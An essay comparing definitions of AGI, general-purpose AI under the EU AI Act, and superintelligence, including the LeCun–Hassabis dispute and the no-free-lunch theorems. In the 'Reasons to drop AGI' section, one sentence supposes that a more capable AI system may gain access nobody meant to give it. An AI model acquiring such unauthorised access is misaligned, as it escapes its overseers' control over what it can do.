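- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developers can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together.

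Amodei wanted to describe what such a system could do for medicine, poverty and other problems, and he didn't propose the list as a test. It still works fairly well as one because people can check each item separately. ChatGPT clearly failed in 2023, since it couldn't work alone for days. Astra can use a mouse and the internet, but its mistakes on office workflows make the third item doubtful. The first item has the same weakness as "smarter than humans". Amodei's examples include proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, and a model could plainly prove the theorems without being able to write the novels.

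*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which Yann LeCun co-wrote, argues that AI research should abandon generality as a goal and that even people aren't general. The paper contends that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, isn't good at chess compared with an ordinary chess program, and that people think he is only because they compare him with other people. On this view, humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for their survival and can't see how much lies outside that range.

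Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but it refutes only the claim that people could solve every possible problem, which hardly anyone means by calling them generally intelligent.

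One proposed replacement for AGI is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. It is measured by how quickly a system learns something new. The paper that proposes the term acknowledges that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but rejects his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

Part of their case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. They conclude that nobody could build a system with strong ability at everything computable, and they criticize Legg and Hutter's definition on this ground. But most possible problems have no pattern to learn, so a system could average poorly over all of them and still do well at everything people care about. Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't weight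 all problems equally, and it sets no minimum score.

Goldfeder and colleagues also require a good definition to be assessable, but theirs only partly meets that requirement. Anyone measuring how fast a system learns still has to choose which tasks it should learn. Among tasks beyond human ability, the definition counts only those with "utility", a word they leave others to define. The phrase "economically valuable" in OpenAI's Charter has the same problem.

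The argument for specialisation also fits awkwardly with the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. That is sensible advice about finished products, but a system that can *become* the best at either must start out extremely broad. Their definition still relies on generality, but in what a system can learn rather than in what it does, as Chollet and Voss had already proposed.

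It is at least clear which systems meet the standard of "any task humans can do". The tasks include plumbing, and a system that can't learn even one of them doesn't qualify. ChatGPT didn't qualify in 2023, and Astra doesn't either, no matter how quickly it learns games.

### Terms that describe unevenness or avoid the question

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" to describe how language models solve hard mathematical problems but fail at very easy ones. The next year Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, used "artificial jagged intelligence" on a podcast and thought Karpathy might have coined it. The phrase describes uneven abilities well, and it fits both ChatGPT and Astra. But it also fits a pocket calculator, so without some requirement of breadth it doesn't distinguish a chatbot from the narrow programs that came before it.

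The term "foundation model" was meant to describe a way of building AI. Researchers at Stanford University introduced it in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. GPT-4 and the model inside Astra both qualify. So does BERT, a 2018 Google language model that couldn't hold a conversation, because a model can meet the definition even if it performs poorly before being adapted.

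"Frontier model" spread in 2023 among companies and governments concerned about the most advanced systems. The British government's definition for its AI safety summit that November covered general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. GPT-4 met that definition in 2023 but wouldn't now, although its parameters are the same. A regulator may want a category that changes as the technology advances, but knowing that a model belongs to it reveals little about what the model can do.

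### General-purpose AI in European law

European lawmakers had to settle the question because companies needed to know which models the rules covered. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI. It regulated systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. Madiega (2023) explains in *General-purpose artificial intelligence* that scientists warned this created a loophole for systems with no single purpose.

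The Council, which represents the member states, tried to close this gap by adding a part on AI systems with many possible purposes. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* dates the Council's text to 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. The Council's definition covered systems that the provider *intended* to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition and translation. By that definition, a simple transcription program could be general-purpose, because many different businesses need transcripts.

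Three months later, Madiega was still using the old two-way division in a briefing for the European Parliament, one of the institutions drafting the law. He gave speech recognition as an example of narrow AI and described general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT as "a new wave of AGI technologies", while IBM was calling ChatGPT narrow. Among lawyers, Calderonio (2023) pointed out in *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* that nobody knew how many tasks an AI must be able to do to count as general.

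Parliament adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act final negotiations can begin after Parliament vote* (2023) gives the two definitions:

- A general purpose AI system is one that people can use in, and adapt to, a wide range of applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed".
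- A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data at scale and design for "generality of output", and that people can adapt to many distinct tasks.

The Council's earlier definition depended on whether the provider intended the system to have general uses, while Parliament's first definition depended on whether it had uses that nobody had specifically planned. Parliament's version comes closer to describing what makes a chatbot unusual, but it is harder to apply because people find unplanned uses for almost any tool.

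In a note during the final negotiations, the Council of the EU (2023) asked member states to accept separate treatment of general-purpose models and general-purpose systems. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, keeps that separation for legal certainty (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 97*). GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, and the Austrian regulator RTR gives ChatGPT, which is built on such a model, as an example of a general-purpose system.

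Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models still in research or development. It sets no human benchmark, so a model can be general-purpose without matching a human at anything. Of the five properties that "general" used to cover, the definition requires breadth and an unspecified level of competence, but not learning after training, setting its own goals or coping with the unfamiliar.

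"Significant generality" is no more precise than the phrases in definitions of AGI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that the Act gives companies no specific criteria, and that a precise list of tasks isn't feasible. The guidelines therefore offer a rough criterion that a company can check for itself. A model is presumptively general-purpose if:

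1. its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs; and
2. it can generate language, or can produce images or video from text.

The threshold comes from a passage in the Act that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as significantly general. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and token. A billion-parameter model would reach 10²³ after about 17 trillion tokens:

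6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations, so it meets the criterion. GPT-2 was far smaller and falls well short. The criterion therefore dates the first general-purpose language models to around 2020. Sloan dates AGI from the same year, but the criterion does not classify these models as AGI.

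Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10²². The European Commission raised it after deciding that its examples of smaller models didn't represent the models the law was aimed at, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. That is a reasonable way to decide whom to regulate, but it has nothing to do with the point at which a model becomes general.

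Training compute is, in the guidelines' own words, "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The examples show how imperfect. Each of these models has used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold:

| What developers trained the model to do | Meets the rough criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribe speech, and nothing else | Yes | No |
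| Generate songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
| Model the weather | No | No |

The transcriber produces text and the song generator produces sung words, so both meet the criterion, but the European Commission excludes them if they can competently perform only "a narrow set of tasks". The Commission also says that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion, which seems to be a mistake, since such a model doesn't make images from text. It excludes that model too. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts if it is unusually general.

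The number of operations therefore creates a presumption that a model is general-purpose, but the range of tasks it can perform is decisive. This gives a sensible answer for a transcriber, but other cases are harder. A model that transcribes, translates and summarises meetings in forty languages could be said to perform three tasks, 120 tasks, or the single task of taking minutes, and the guidelines don't settle which. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues favour defining foundation models by their general-purpose capabilities, using standardised evaluations. The European Commission says it may take benchmarks into account in future, but someone would still have to choose the tasks and the pass mark.

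A rough boundary is workable in the law partly because less depends on it than on the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. A company whose model is covered has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The interpretation in the guidelines isn't binding, but the Court of Justice can give one that is if the company disputes the classification.

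A second, stricter category covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's text, on the Future of Life Institute site, defines the relevant "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so even this category measures models against other models rather than people.

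GPT-4 and the model inside Astra therefore both clearly fall within the law's category. Because both are well inside it, the category doesn't distinguish between them and can't be used to measure whether AI has become more general since 2023.

### The return of superintelligence

While regulators were avoiding comparisons with people, companies adopted the term "superintelligence", which makes a much stronger one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that Karnofsky quotes. In June 2025, Altman called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight".

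Bostrom's definition has the same kinds of gap as the Charter's. It doesn't specify how much "greatly" is, which domains are of interest, or which humans to compare with. ChatGPT in 2023 and Astra still clearly don't meet it, because both are far from the boundary. But the term AGI was also easy to apply in 2002, when every program was far from qualifying, so this is only a weak reason to prefer "superintelligence". Superintelligence may be harder to judge when systems get close to it. People can check a proof they couldn't have found, but they may be unable to tell whether a machine's economic policy is better than the best human one.

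The meaning of "superintelligence" has already begun to broaden. In November 2025 Suleyman announced that Microsoft would pursue "humanist superintelligence", which he described as tending towards specific domains, with medicine as an early example. A system that far exceeds doctors at diagnosis but does nothing else would be superhuman narrow AI, and if it counts as superintelligence, then chess engines such as Deep Blue arguably do too.

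The U.S. government took up the term "super intelligence" in September 2026. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on 25 September. The Chinese statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls and outside auditing. They apply to the companies that signed, so they can take effect without anyone deciding whether a particular system is superintelligent.

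## Where the three-way scheme fails and where it still works

The companies that signed the White House accord don't have to decide whether their models are narrow AI, AGI or superintelligence. Anyone who does try to sort AI systems into those three boxes will find some of them easy and others nearly impossible. This table judges six cases on the five properties that "general" used to cover, going by the evidence so far:

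| | Breadth | Level | Transfer | Continued learning | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above people | None | None | None |
| Chess engine | One game | Above every person | None | Usually none | Only within a game |
| Speech transcriber | One function | Good | To new voices and sentences | None | None |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Very wide, but only text | Mixed | Disputed | Within a conversation | Very little |
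| Agent of 2026 | Very wide, including computer use | Superhuman to poor | Strong in unfamiliar games, less certain elsewhere | Through saved notes | Considerable, but with frequent errors |
| Adult human | Wide | Skilled at some things | Strong | Lifelong | High |

The calculator, the chess engine and the transcriber are plainly narrow. Only their level could make them seem general, and nobody sorts by level alone, because that would make a pocket calculator a superintelligence. The adult is what most people had in mind by "general". The two language-model rows are harder to classify. Someone who cares most about breadth will call ChatGPT general, while someone who cares most about continued learning or autonomy will call it narrow.

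There are four common diagnoses of what has gone wrong:

- Vagueness: the scheme has no sharp lines, and chatbots fall near one.
- Several dimensions: the five properties come apart, so no single line can order all systems.
- The wrong unit: people haven't agreed whether to classify the model, the product or the whole system.
- A faulty yardstick: human intelligence isn't general, so it can't define AGI.

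Each calls for a different repair, so it matters which of them explains the dispute.

### No sharp line

A vague word works well enough as long as most cases are clear. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, for example, but we can usually tell whether a man is bald. If vagueness is the only problem, chatbots are borderline cases, and people could either agree on a cut-off or stop arguing.

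Some of the dispute does look like this. Scientific American quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer probably wouldn't agree on "the month or even the year" of its arrival. Historians can't agree on the year the Industrial Revolution began either, which does little harm. People have also started adding qualifiers, much as they say "thinning" instead of "bald". In December 2025, for example, Shane Legg said that "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028.

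But vagueness should produce small disagreements near a border. Sloan dates AGI to 2020, whereas Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" it, as Fortune (2026) reported. If one person calls a head bald and another says the same head is nowhere near bald, they probably mean different things by the word. A cut-off wouldn't settle this kind of disagreement, because the two sides would first have to agree on what to measure.

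### Properties that come apart

"Alive" is a better comparison than "bald". Viruses carry genes and evolve, but they have no metabolism of their own and can reproduce only inside a cell. They have some properties of living things and lack others, which is different from being halfway along a scale from stones to dogs. ChatGPT similarly has some of the properties expected of general AI and lacks others.

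It is safe to call one system more general than another if it is at least as good on all five properties. By this test, the agent of 2026 is more general than ChatGPT of 2022. But if the properties were unrelated, one of two systems would be ahead on all five in only one of 16 comparisons (2 × ½⁵). The agent and the adult human can't be ranked this way, because the agent can discuss far more subjects than any adult, but an adult learns much more from a month in a new job.

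People also add to the confusion by using "general" in other senses. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight from machine learning alone in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. One, from 1965, is the ability to accept a problem stated in a general language, which chatbots plainly have. Another is the ability to perform well on data unlike anything in training, which Goertzel doubts chatbots have.

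Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to *do* tasks or *learn* them, and by whether it must handle any task, any important task, any task humans can do, or any important task humans can do. These choices allow eight definitions, not counting differences in the pass mark.

The properties may not occur together again, even as AI progresses. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that some cognitive abilities are in tension. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but they plan poorly for the long term because their minds are changing so fast. She thinks similar limits apply to machines. If so, developers may have to give up some of one property to get more of another.

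Human intelligence is the only agreed example of general intelligence, or as Bakshi puts it, a sample of one. People have all five properties, so studying people alone also can't show which of them general intelligence requires and which just happen to come with being human.

This diagnosis explains the dispute better than vagueness does. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig relied on breadth, Marcus on reliability, Goertzel on transfer and Voss on continued learning, and their verdicts mostly follow from those choices. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, reached both verdicts. The Decoder reports that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

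### Model, product or whole system

Suppose a bank puts a language model behind a web form that only sorts complaints into twelve categories. The form is as narrow as a transcriber, but the model inside it could draft a contract if the bank let anyone ask. The question "Is this AI narrow?" therefore has different correct answers for the product and the model. The harness, meaning the software around the model, can also make a system less narrow. Astra's harness raised its score on the ARC games from about 63% to 99% with no change to its parameters.

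LeCun's criticism of language models shows how the choice of unit can decide an argument. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss systems in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. LeCun says that language models don't search for solutions, and that these systems, which do, are "no longer pure LLMs". If every added part turns a language model into something else, no added part can show that language models have overcome a limitation. An opponent who counts the whole system could agree completely with LeCun about how it works and still say that the limitation has gone.

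Naming the unit being classified easily fixes this problem. Exam boards do something similar when they state whether candidates may bring a calculator. "Astra with this harness and these tools" is a clumsy name, but people can test that system and argue about the result.

Classifying the wrong unit can't be the main cause of the dispute, though. People disagreed over how to classify ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022, when it was little more than a model with a chat window and had hardly any harness. The unit problem has grown since then because developers now add so much around the model.

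### LeCun and Hassabis on the human yardstick

In December 2025, on the podcast The Information Bottleneck, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said that people can't see the problems outside their range and that they play chess badly compared with machines, two points that reappeared in his paper with Goldfeder. He said people are worse at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

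The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives Hassabis's reply on X, where he wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In the same reply, he argued that brains are "extremely general" in the sense that a Turing machine is, given enough time and memory. He then used the chess example to support his own view, saying he was struck that people had *invented* chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

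LeCun's chess example concerns how well people perform a task, not how many kinds of task they can learn. A beginner who loses every game has still learned to play. To show that human intelligence is narrow, LeCun would need tasks that people can't learn at all. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest echolocation, which many animals do far better than people, but some blind people learn to judge distances from the echoes of their tongue clicks. There are surely tasks that no human could learn, but "general" is the wrong word only if enough of them are useful.

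Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory has the opposite fault, because it counts too many systems as general. A simple program that tried every possible solution in turn would also succeed eventually. His point about inventing chess is much better, because it describes something that people do with their actual brains in an ordinary lifetime and that a chess engine can't do.

Another, more modest defence of calling people general is to compare them with machines. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, reports that many researchers consider people generalists in comparison with "machine savants like calculators". On this view "general" is a relative term, like "tall", so an intelligence can be general without being able to handle every problem that could exist.

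Another fault of the human yardstick is that it changes over time. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren who program or pass calculus do things that people couldn't do a few hundred years ago. He doesn't think this necessarily makes them more intelligent than adults of the past. A machine could therefore match a typical adult of 1700 at mathematics but fall well short of one from 2026.

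Still, this diagnosis doesn't explain why people classify chatbots differently. Hassabis thinks general intelligence exists and LeCun doesn't, yet both denied that the models of the time were close to human level. LeCun told Manyika that he disagreed with "the word general" but had no doubt that machines would eventually be as intelligent as people in all domains.

### What "no free lunch" shows

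LeCun also has a mathematical argument, which again relies on the "no free lunch" theorems that the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. LeCun told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence, for the same reason that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

For example, suppose a learner has to predict whether the fourth day of a four-day record was wet or dry from the first three days. There are 16 possible records. The rule "same as yesterday" is right for 8 of them, and "opposite of yesterday" is right for the other 8. Every other rule also gets exactly 8, because the records form 8 pairs that differ only in the fourth day, and a rule is right for one record in each pair. Averaged over all possible records, no rule does better than guessing.

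The theorems extend this result to learning in general, for cases the learner hasn't seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives an example. Two scientists test the same set of learning methods on held-out data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. On average over all possible problems, the second scientist does as well as the first.

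Real problems aren't a random sample of all possible problems, so the equal weighting in the no free lunch theorems doesn't describe them. Wolpert himself says that the theorems are not an argument for treating all problems as equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how odd the equal weighting is. A short program can reproduce data that contain a pattern, but of all possible strings of a given length, at most one in 524,288 (2¹⁻²⁰) can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all possible datasets is therefore an average over almost pure noise.

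Real data are much more regular, and very different subjects share some of that regularity. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into pictures and fed them to image-recognition networks. The networks generalised well, although the "pictures" had no visual structure. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before any training. A single learner biased towards simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields, which is why one type of network has replaced many specialised programs.

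Wolpert warns that a particular learner won't necessarily do well just because real problems aren't equally likely. Its assumptions have to fit the problems it meets. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg, 2022) argues that many standard methods require the user to supply assumptions for each application, so we should judge them by how well they learn given those assumptions. We need evidence to tell whether the assumptions of a brain or a language model fit the world, because no theorem guarantees that they do and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule it out.

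Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but time spent on one task can help with many others. A pupil who learns arithmetic, for example, doesn't have to learn it again for accountancy, physics and cooking.

The theorems show that a learner can't be good at everything conceivable, and that it needs some assumptions about the world to learn anything. Hassabis accepts this and grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning. But the theorems don't rule out a machine that can learn everything people can. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) remarks that if real problems had no structure to exploit, general intelligence would be essentially futile, "which contradicts our experience".

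### The boundary with superintelligence

A system might prove theorems no mathematician can prove but write poor reports and keep losing track of long projects. The leading models of 2026 look a good deal like this. If AGI requires an adult's competence across the board, such a system fits none of the three categories. It can attempt too many kinds of work to be narrow, it is not competent enough at some of them to be AGI, and it does not greatly exceed people at nearly everything, as a superintelligence must. The "Levels of AGI" grid would rate it by what it can do at most tasks, so its overall rating would not reflect its mathematical ability.

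The scheme also suggests that AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superhuman. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with a quotation from a speaker who expects AGI "very, very soon" and artificial superintelligence after that. The order is right for a single ability such as chess, where programs were first worse than the best players, then about as good, then better.

An AI system with a mix of abilities may never go through the middle stage, in which it is simply human-level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled adult scores 1 on every ability, and that a system scores 8 on mathematics and 0.25 on managing long projects. If both of the system's scores double every year, after two years it will match the adult at managing projects and score 32 on mathematics. It will have gone from being too uneven for AGI to being far beyond people in at least one field.

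Developers are unlikely to build a system that is only human-level at everything, because none would leave out the arithmetic a pocket calculator can do. AGI therefore has to mean *at least* human-level, not *about* human-level. By that definition, every superintelligence that also matches people at the few tasks where it doesn't surpass them is an AGI, so the two categories overlap instead of following one another. *Turing cycles* notes that people often use the terms interchangeably, which is perhaps unsurprising given this overlap.

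The time a system takes to go from AGI to superintelligence depends on its weakest abilities. If they improved quickly, the first AGI might become a superintelligence within months. But if one of them stopped improving, a system could transform mathematics for decades without qualifying as an AGI or a superintelligence.

LeCun prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because he thinks it involves no assumptions about the nature of human intelligence. But "super" also means above something, which in practice is people, so his term has the same gaps as Bostrom's.

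### Reasons to keep the scheme

The word "narrow" is still useful. A hospital that buys a transcriber can test it on recordings of its own doctors and learn roughly how well it works. If the hospital gives the same doctors a chatbot, it can't list in advance what they will ask, so testing one function won't be enough. That difference matters even if nobody ever agrees on what AGI is, and European law makes a similar distinction without comparing AI with people. But the difference only justifies separating narrow AI from everything else, not dividing the rest into AGI and superintelligence.

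Another defence is that AGI names a real research goal. Building a better chess engine is a different project from building a system that can take up unfamiliar work. The contrast has also been productive, since the GPT-2 paper used it to argue for language modelling. Joanna Bryson objects that the division undervalued narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, which later helped machine intelligence advance. Her examples show that researchers can make progress towards a general system without aiming at one, but they don't show that the goal is meaningless.

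Dhar and colleagues would keep "general" and drop "intelligence". They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails, because no single quality can meet the conflicting demands of the three sports. The example is a little unfair, because only the first engineer gets to train for polo. Announcing a fourth sport on the day of the match would be a harder test. Still, the example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing that a single hidden quality produces it.

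### Reasons to drop AGI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AGI is nothing like the goal of the Manhattan Project. When the first atomic bomb exploded, nobody could doubt that the project had succeeded, and the weapon changed world politics almost at once. They think AGI would be neither so obvious nor so sudden, for three reasons:

1. Businesses need many other innovations before a capable system makes them more productive, and people adopt those at a human pace.
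2. Capability isn't the same as power, so there is no critical level of ability beyond which people can't remain in control.
3. People care about AGI because of its effects but have to define it by the properties of a system. The effects depend heavily on how people use the system, so anyone who calls it AGI can only do so meaningfully in hindsight.

"AGI is not a milestone" concludes that declaring that AGI has been achieved would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety. This claim was too strong in May 2025, when OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still gave AGI financial consequences. It became more accurate after the companies changed the terms in 2026.

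A system's power does depend partly on the access people give it, as in the second reason. But a more capable system may be better at getting access that nobody meant to give it, so capability and power aren't fully separate. The third reason applies to transformative AI, which people define by its effects, but someone who defines AGI by what a system can do could test for it on the day of release.

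Even if all three reasons are sound, they count against treating AGI as a milestone, but not against pursuing it as a goal. A student of Japanese can't name the day she became fluent, and nothing dramatic happened that day, but fluency was still a sensible goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do object to the goal. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- The shared word makes people think they agree about what they are trying to build.
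- Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- Researchers treat choices about values as purely technical. Legg and Hutter's "universal" measure is one of the paper's examples.
- Money, fashion or luck selects goals that lack scientific or social merit.
- Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off difficult decisions, which the paper calls "generality debt".
- The field leaves out disciplines and communities that should help to set its goals.

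Generality debt is the most original of these. Unlike a company that sells a transcriber, a company that releases an assistant "for everything" has to decide whether it should give medical advice. It might release the assistant without deciding, and then have to decide in a hurry once patients are relying on it.

The complaint about false agreement is fair too, given how many meanings of AGI are in use. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also say that privacy and fairness are contested concepts, and that disagreement over privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new circumstances. Nobody proposes to stop pursuing privacy because people define it differently. So disagreement over AGI is a good reason for researchers to say which version they are working on, but it isn't by itself a reason to give up on AGI.

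They recommend that the field pursue many specific goals instead. If it needs one unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is admirable but even harder to test for than AGI. Specific goals are more promising because they can be tested. A team can measure, for example, whether it has halved a transcriber's errors on the speech of stroke patients. But a single-purpose program could meet that goal, and other single-purpose programs could meet every other specific goal. Building a system that can take on jobs nobody specified in advance is a different goal, and researchers who pursue it will need some name for it.
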